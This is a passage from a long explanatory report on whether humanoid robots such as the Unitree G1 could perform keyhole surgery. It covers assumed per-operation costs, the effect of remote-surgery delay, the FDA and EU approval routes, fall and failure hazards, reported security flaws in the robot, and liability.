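No hospital has published the cost of an operation with a humanoid, so any comparison needs assumptions. Suppose a hospital pays $60,000 for the EDU robot and $140,000 for the console, camera and other equipment, uses the system for 250 operations a year and replaces it after four years. That spreads the $200,000 over 1,000 operations. Suppose also that maintenance costs $25,000 a year, instruments cost $1,000 per operation (between the published figures for da Vinci and for surgery by hand), and one engineer attends each operation for two hours at $100 an hour.

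| Cost per operation | Humanoid (assumed) | da Vinci (published estimates) | By hand (published estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and console | $200 | $1,038 | None |
| Service | $100 | $663 | None |
| Instruments | $1,000 | $1,309 | $534 |
| Engineer | $200 | None | None |
| Total before operating time | $1,500 | $3,010 | $534 |

Before any difference in operating time is counted, an operation with the humanoid costs $1,510 less than one with da Vinci. If the operating room and its usual staff cost $40 a minute, that saving disappears once the humanoid takes 38 minutes longer, and an operation that took an hour longer would cost $890 more. Recalibrating the robot eight times at three minutes each, as may have happened in the first pig operation, would alone add $960.

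The robot's price has little effect on the cost per operation in this calculation. Replacing the $60,000 robot with a $16,000 one would save $44 per operation, about the cost of one minute of operating-room time. Shortening the setup would do more to make humanoids economical for surgery than cutting their price.

The costs of regulation and liability could matter more, and the humanoid's price may not yet include them. If a surgical version raised the whole system's price from $200,000 to $1 million, each operation would cost $800 more, and the humanoid could take only 18 minutes longer than da Vinci before losing its cost advantage.

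Training also adds to the cost. Mukadam and colleagues report that operating times with dedicated robots fall over a surgeon's first several dozen operations. If each new surgeon took an extra 30 minutes in each of their first 30 operations with the humanoid, the lost time would cost the hospital $36,000 per surgeon, more than twice the list price of the basic G1.

Even if the operations take the same time, surgery with the humanoid costs $966 more than surgery by hand. It would still cost more if the hospital got the robot and console for free, because the assumed instruments and engineer alone cost $1,200. The humanoid would have to prevent enough conversions, complications or days in hospital to make up the difference, and there are no patient results to suggest that it would.

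A hospital that does few operations is a more promising customer for the humanoid. If it used either robot a quarter as often, owning and servicing the robot would cost four times as much per operation. Da Vinci would then cost about $8,100 and the humanoid $2,400, so the humanoid could take well over two hours longer and still be cheaper. This is an argument for low-priced robots in small hospitals, and it would hold even if several of the assumptions were far off.

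But a surgeon who worked only at such a hospital would get little practice. At about 60 operations a year, the surgeon would need five to seven and a half years to reach the 300 to 450 operations that the learning-curve study estimated for da Vinci, longer than the assumed life of the robot. The small hospital would therefore probably need an experienced surgeon to operate remotely.

### Surgeons for places that have none

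The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated in 2015 that five billion people lacked access to safe and affordable surgery and anaesthesia. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036. Yip told UC San Diego that building special operating rooms or finding large teams for dedicated robots would be prohibitively expensive in remote places with little money.

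Teleoperation can save surgeons some travel time. A surgeon who drives two hours each way to a rural clinic could spend those four hours operating. Patients might also avoid a long journey, which matters to people who can't leave work or children for several days.

A remote surgeon still needs people at the patient's hospital to give the anaesthetic, place the ports, assist at the table and, with the G1, place the clips. A hospital without a surgeon on site could not have done either pig operation, even with a perfect connection to San Diego.

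Emergencies are even harder to handle remotely. If an instrument tears a large blood vessel, somebody on site has to open the abdomen and stop the bleeding within minutes. A robot failure or lost connection could also force the local team to finish the operation. A clinician who can handle all this can probably remove an ordinary gallbladder by hand, so the remote surgeon would add little. Remote control is more useful when the local surgeon can handle emergencies but lacks a speciality, such as rectal cancer surgery. However, the G1 is least suited to these specialist operations.

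Many gallbladder patients can also wait and travel. For them, a remote robot has to compete with a bus trip to the nearest large hospital or a surgeon who visits monthly and operates by hand.

The battlefield, which Liu also mentioned, is difficult for different reasons. Surgeons usually treat severe abdominal bleeding through a large open cut, because blood quickly blocks a keyhole camera's view. A humanoid that could only hold keyhole instruments would be little help to the most urgent casualties. It might be more useful for helping to move patients or supplies, if it could keep its footing.

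### Distance and delay

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the surgeon is 1,000 km away, sending a command and receiving the picture takes at least 10 ms, and real networks add more. At 10,000 km the minimum is 100 ms. Adding the G1's local delay of 156 ms would bring the total above 250 ms, and an instrument moving at 20 mm a second would travel about 5 mm before the surgeon could see the result. Within one country, the robot's own delay would usually be a bigger problem than the distance.

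Satellites in low orbits can add only tens of milliseconds of delay, whereas a signal relayed both ways through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, takes almost half a second. Liu suggested that humanoids could perform surgery even in space. A surgeon on Earth might be able to operate remotely on a patient in low orbit, but a signal to the Moon and back takes about 2.6 seconds. A robot on the Moon would need enough autonomy to avoid doing damage while the surgeon waited for the picture.

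Surgeons have operated over long distances with dedicated robots since 2001, when a team in New York used a robot called ZEUS to remove the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg. The delay was about 155 ms, including the time for the video to return across the Atlantic. The San Diego team's humanoid took about as long to move its hand over a local connection, not counting the return of the video.

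More recent operations have covered greater distances. In June 2025, Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola using Toumai, a dedicated robot from the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot. A surgical team stayed with the patient in case something went wrong. In January 2026, the BMJ published a randomised trial in which Chinese surgeons used a dedicated robot to operate on 72 patients with kidney or prostate disease, either remotely or locally. Remote surgery was about as reliable as local surgery. The trial was too small to rule out rare failures, such as a lost connection at a dangerous moment, but it is much stronger evidence than anyone has for remote surgery with a humanoid.

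Surgeons in these operations used dedicated robots to operate from another continent, which also weakens the claim that access requires a new kind of robot. The remaining obstacles are mostly cost, local staff, and reliable power and networks. A humanoid's low price helps only with cost.

### Smaller dedicated robots

Hospitals that can't afford or fit a da Vinci can consider other dedicated surgical robots instead of waiting for humanoids. Versius, from the British company CMR Surgical, puts each arm on its own small cart, so staff can move the arms between rooms and use only as many as they need. Dexter, from the Swiss company Distalmotion, lets the surgeon switch between the robot and hand-held instruments during an operation. SSi Mantra, developed in India by SS Innovations, is intended partly to lower costs.

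Maestro, from Moon Surgical, is an especially close rival to humanoid robots for routine gallbladder surgery. Its two arms hold the camera and ordinary keyhole instruments at the bedside while the surgeon operates by hand, so the surgeon keeps the sense of touch and can still change instruments in seconds. Maestro therefore offers much of what the San Diego team wants from a humanoid assistant, though it can't fetch supplies or clean the room.

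Manufacturers negotiate most prices privately, so a fair comparison is difficult. But if a smaller robot's equipment and service cost half as much as da Vinci's in the worked example, and its instruments cost the same, an operation would cost about $2,160. The humanoid's cost advantage would shrink to $660, and 16 or 17 extra minutes of operating time would eliminate it.

Having a surgeon hold the wristed instrument would be cheaper than using any of these robots. Under the same assumptions, an operation would cost $1,000, because the hospital would need no robot, console or engineer. The instrument takes practice, but trained medical students moved pegs faster with it by hand than San Diego's senior surgeons did through the humanoid. A hospital that wanted bending tips for a few difficult operations could start with the handheld instrument.

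## Approval, safety and security

A hospital needs official permission to use a robot on patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it. The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). No humanoid appears to be among them.

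### How a surgical robot reaches American patients

Developers usually start with bench and animal tests. To try a new robot on people, they need an investigational device exemption (IDE), which lets surgeons use an unauthorised device in a study. If the device could seriously harm patients, both FDA and an ethics board must approve the study. Even an established robot needs an IDE to be studied for an unapproved use, such as treating cancer, according to FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*.

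A developer can then bring the robot to market in one of three ways:

- **510(k) clearance:** the developer shows that the robot is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question.
- **De Novo classification:** this is for a new type of device with no suitable comparison, if FDA thinks that specific rules can keep its risks acceptable.
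- **Premarket approval:** this is the strictest route, for the riskiest devices, and usually requires large clinical trials.

The FDA cleared da Vinci for general keyhole surgery in 2000, and Intuitive has since used the 510(k) route many times to add models, instruments and operations. In October 2024 the FDA authorized Versius, a British robot with each arm on its own cart, through the De Novo route. Later robots can use a De Novo device as the comparison for a 510(k), as MedTech Dive noted.

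FDA has 120 days by law to decide a De Novo request, according to the order reproduced in Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*. FDA took about ten months to decide on MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery, and almost eleven to decide on Versius.

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Versius Surgical System* gives a good idea of the evidence a humanoid would need, because FDA authorised Versius for the operation the G1 performed on pigs.

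| | Versius at authorisation | G1 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removals in live pigs | 6 | 2 |
| Follow-up of the pigs | About 28 days for three of them | None reported |
| Version used on the pigs | Finished product | Research prototype |
| Gallbladder removals in patients | 60 | None |
| Tests with users | 16 surgical teams operating on cadavers | Two practice-box exercises, with 18 and 13 people, and a survey of 4 staff |

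The 60 patients were in Poland and India, and neither study had a comparison group. Surgeons completed 59 of the operations with the robot and converted one to open surgery because of difficult anatomy. That patient later had two serious complications, which the investigators judged unrelated to Versius. They attributed no serious complications to the robot, but with only 60 operations, the true rate of such complications could still be as high as about 5% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

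The FDA did not require proof that Versius was better than surgery by hand, or that it avoided rare bile duct injuries. A humanoid's developer could probably also win authorisation after testing on dozens of patients instead of thousands. Placing the clips by hand might not rule out authorisation either, because none of the five instruments the FDA lists for Versius is a clip applier.

### Which route a humanoid might take

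The humanoid seems more likely to need De Novo classification than 510(k) clearance. A developer could seek a 510(k) by comparing it with Versius, since a surgeon at a console would use either robot to remove gallbladders. But FDA defines Versius's type as having several "individual, fully positionable" interfaces with the patient, and two arms on one torso fit that description poorly because moving the torso moves both. A robot that has to balance also raises safety questions that a braked cart does not.

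Bolting the humanoid to a stand and locking its software would make it more like existing robots, and might make a 510(k) possible. Adding autonomy would make it less like them and a 510(k) less likely. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a guide for manufacturers, puts 86% of cleared surgical robots at level 1 on an autonomy scale that goes up to 5. It says robots at level 4, which would operate independently under supervision, would probably need premarket approval.

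In September 2026, FDA published a 50-page draft guidance for makers of surgical robots, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). The draft covers subjects including stability, delay, instrument control, wireless technology, sterilisation and clinical data. Industry and patient groups have asked FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and answer questions about animal testing, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

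*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are also among the agency's guidance priorities for the financial year ending in September 2027. On 2 and 3 December 2026, FDA held a workshop on weighing the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated devices, which it announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026). A company planning a humanoid today would therefore have to guess at some of the rules it will face.

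In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a CE mark before it can be sold. The manufacturer states what the robot is for, and an independent organisation called a notified body, rather than a central agency, checks the evidence. Versius got its CE mark in 2019, and surgeons had used it in more than 26,000 operations by the time the FDA authorised it five years later, according to *CMR Surgical wins FDA nod for surgical robot Versius* (Deswal, 2024). A humanoid might not reach the European market so long before the US one, because stricter European rules took effect in 2021.

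### A defined system for stated uses

The FDA authorises a whole system for a specific use. For Versius, the system includes the console, the carts and their arms, the camera, the instruments and the sterile drapes. Versius is authorised for removing gallbladders in adults aged 22 or over, and MIRA for freeing the colon in adults who are at least 5 feet tall and weigh at least 100 pounds.

Even small changes can require a new clearance. Medtronic needed one for a single instrument on its Hugo robot, according to Ortho Spine News' *Medtronic announces FDA clearance for LigaSure™ RAS Maryland instrument* (2026). Innolitics reports that Intuitive had to submit a study of patient records to remove the precaution on da Vinci's label about cancer outcomes after prostate removal.

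FDA has cleared the ArtiSential instruments that the G1 held, but for use in a surgeon's hand. They form a new system when combined with the robot, the mount, the motor that works the jaws, the control software and the console. A hospital could not simply replace the G1 with a newer model or have it use any grasper in stock. FDA requires Versius's label to identify compatible devices, and a humanoid would probably need a similar list. The robot could still use instruments made for people, but only those its developer had tested.

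These rules weaken the argument for a general-purpose robot, though one platform can be cleared for new uses step by step. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a third surgical approach for the Anovo robot, according to its maker, Momentis Surgical (2026). The evidence for an added use can be modest. In 2021, the maker of the Senhance robot supported a 510(k) for an anti-reflux operation with the records of 34 patients and published results from other studies, according to Innolitics.

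A new robot can start with approval for more than one operation. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava for several kinds of general surgery, including stomach reduction and appendix removal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). CMR Surgical has moved more slowly. The FDA cleared its newer model, Versius Plus, for gallbladder removal too, and the company is still seeking clearance for further uses, according to Medical Device Network.

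These examples are all operations, but Yip wants a robot that also does other hospital work. Fetching supplies and cleaning floors probably wouldn't need FDA's permission, because neither is a medical use. When a product has both medical and other functions, FDA's policy is to review the medical ones and consider whether the others could interfere with them. A developer might satisfy the agency by giving the robot a separate surgical mode whose software didn't change when the robot learned other tasks.

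Software updates are a similar problem, but probably not every update would need new clinical evidence. Some need no new submission, and the makers of Versius and MIRA only have to list those in a yearly report. The FDA can also agree in advance to a plan for specified future changes.

Updates that the surgical company does not control are harder to manage. An August 2026 FDA paper discusses medical devices built on another company's foundation model, the kind of broadly trained AI that Yip proposes for surgical robots. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the model's developer may change it without the device maker asking. FDA suggested that AI developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, but device makers would still have to prove their own products safe. A humanoid like the one Yip proposes could depend on one outside company for its AI and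 another for the software that moves its joints.

### Hazards at the operating table

Dedicated surgical robots also fail. Most of the reports the FDA receives about them describe malfunctions, such as broken parts or image problems, that generally did not injure anyone. The FDA has received reports of injuries and deaths as well, though a report alone doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm.

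Versius passed testing to IEC 80601-2-77, the main international safety standard for surgical robots, but that standard was not written with balancing robots in mind. The International Organization for Standardization began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. A factory can keep people away from a robot that might fall, but a surgical robot has to work beside the patient. A humanoid's developer would probably have to combine the two standards and add its own tests.

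| Hazard | Safeguard in dedicated robots | Possible safeguard in a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Falling or shifting | Heavy, braked base that stays stable when someone pushes it | Rigid stand or clamp |
| Overheating | Arms that can work through a full, worst-case operation | Stronger or better-cooled motors, with an early warning |
| Loss of the pivot | Mechanical linkage, or software with a fixed base | Fixed base and constant tracking of the port |
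| Excess force | Testing of how hard the arms lift and pull | Force sensors and limits on the motors |
| Loss of connection | Arms that stop and hold their position | The same, with a surgeon at the bedside |
| Fault while instruments are inside | Arms that don't sag after a single failure | Brakes and a quick way to detach each instrument |

Falling is the hazard that most clearly distinguishes a humanoid from existing surgical robots. Cutting the power to a robot on a cart can make it safer, but a standing humanoid needs power to stay upright. The speed of a fall can be roughly estimated by modelling the G1 as a rigid body with its centre of mass 70 cm above the floor. If it were leaning by one degree when it stopped balancing, it would be leaning by three degrees about half a second later. By then, a hand 1 m above the floor would have moved 3.5 cm, with an instrument still inside the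 patient. If the knees gave way, the robot would fall faster.

The San Diego team's harness might catch a falling robot, but it would not necessarily prevent the first few centimetres of movement. A rigid stand would, and the Johns Hopkins team took a similar precaution by fixing its G1 to a chair.

Arms can also fail while the body stays upright. CMR Surgical had to show that after a single fault, a Versius instrument would not droop or press on tissue under its own weight. According to Liang and colleagues, humanoids increasingly have low-impedance motors, which yield when pushed. That helps if the robot bumps into a nurse, but an arm with such motors and no brakes could sag if the power failed.

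The pivot may be less of an obstacle to authorisation than the comparison with da Vinci suggests, because FDA has already accepted Versius, which holds the pivot with software instead of a mechanical linkage. Staff move each instrument around in its port during setup, and the software calculates the pivot's position. However, Versius uses arms designed for the purpose, mounted on a braked cart. The G1's developers would have to show that their software-held pivot still worked when the robot swayed or a drape blurred the camera's view of the port.

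The surgeons wanted the robot to have stronger arms, but a stronger arm can do more damage if it moves incorrectly. Limiting motor force alone would be crude, because the force that safely lifts a gallbladder could tear a duct. Sensors near the instrument would give better control, but they would add another part that has to be sterile.

If the connection fails, the safest immediate response is usually for the robot to hold still. This is safe only for a while, because the patient keeps breathing and may be bleeding, so someone at the table must be able to take over.

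After a more serious fault, the instruments have to come out in a controlled way, as the surgeon interviewed by Cho and colleagues asked. Pulling back automatically could be dangerous if the jaws were holding tissue, and a bent tip may not fit through the port, so the robot would first have to release the tissue and straighten the instrument.

Hand-held instruments could be an advantage in an emergency. If the mount released quickly even without power, the assistant could take the handle, open the jaws and withdraw the instrument, or even continue the operation with it. A da Vinci instrument has no handle for operating it by hand. Liang and colleagues describe a mechanism for swapping tools but do not report testing it in an emergency.

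### Security and supply

Researchers have found serious security flaws in Unitree's robots. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several models, including the G1, that let a nearby attacker take full control of a robot. An infected robot could then infect others. The same month, the security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 was sending data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the user. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

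An attacker who could move a surgical instrument could kill a patient, so fixing security flaws after the robot goes on sale is not enough. Under a law passed in December 2022, makers of connected medical devices must plan how they will find and fix security flaws and list each device's software components. RAPS reports that FDA's guidance covers all three routes to market, and FDA says it also asks for security documents with an IDE application. So a developer would have to deal with security before the first human study.

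According to Innolitics (2026), the February 2026 version of the guidance treats security as part of a manufacturer's whole quality system, including what it buys from suppliers. A company turning the G1 into a surgical robot would therefore have to replace the software already on it or get Unitree's help to account for it. Switching off Bluetooth and using a closed local network would remove many of the risks. But the remote surgery that Liu and Yip hope for is the hardest kind to secure, because a surgeon in another city needs an outside connection.

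Unitree has not publicly committed to supporting surgery. After the pig operations, a spokesperson said that if the report was true, a humanoid had "at least achieved the precision required to perform surgery on pigs" (Li, 2026, *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*). This cautious comment did not address whether Unitree would supply medical customers. A surgical company would need a long-term agreement with Unitree, because a new motor or circuit board could require fresh tests even if Unitree considered it a routine improvement.

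American policy towards Chinese robots adds to the risk. Members of Congress have asked federal agencies to investigate Unitree over alleged links to China's military. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, a process that can lead to tariffs or other restrictions. The rules could change several times during the years it takes to develop and authorise a surgical robot. The San Diego team's control method should work on a humanoid from another country, but the new robot would need its own testing and might cost more.

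### Who might be liable

If a humanoid injured a patient, the surgeon could be liable for a careless decision, the hospital for poor training or maintenance, and the manufacturer for a defect or an inadequate warning. The FDA leaves surgeons' training on robots to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals. In 2017, in a case about a da Vinci prostate operation, the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon, about its dangers.

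The manufacturer is harder to identify when a surgical system combines one company's robot, another's instruments and a third's software. Unitree could point out that it sells the G1 as a civilian robot and tells users to keep a safe distance. The company that adapted the robot for surgery would then be the obvious target for a lawsuit. New European rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, support that view because they count a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. The rules also treat software as a product.

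The route to market can also affect a manufacturer's liability. In the United States, premarket approval protects manufacturers from many claims under state law. A 510(k) clearance is easier to obtain but generally does not provide this protection.

Good records would help distinguish a surgeon's mistake from a robot's error. Versius's console already records data that engineers can examine after an operation. A humanoid would need to record at least the surgeon's commands, the joints' movements and the software's estimates of where the ports were. Without those estimates, a court might not be able to tell whether an instrument hit a duct because the surgeon moved too far or because the estimated port position was wrong.

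### Plans for trials in people

Nobody appears to have announced a human trial of surgery through a humanoid since July 2026. ABC News called the pig operations a significant step before the work moves to human trials, but gave no date for them. Liang and colleagues plan to test other procedures, longer operations and more autonomous tasks, but do not mention a study in patients.

Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Li that humanoids would probably take at least five to ten years to reach the operating room, and would first hold cameras or retract tissue. That seems a reasonable guess for performing surgery, since the G1 still lacks a proper sterile barrier, a steady base and enough strength. The guess also assumes that a company will pay for the work, because universities seldom take a device through authorisation.

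A first study in people could come sooner if it was small. A humanoid on a fixed stand might hold the camera for part of a routine operation, without cutting anything, while an assistant stood ready to take over. The FDA would still want evidence that the robot was sterile, secure and safe if it failed.
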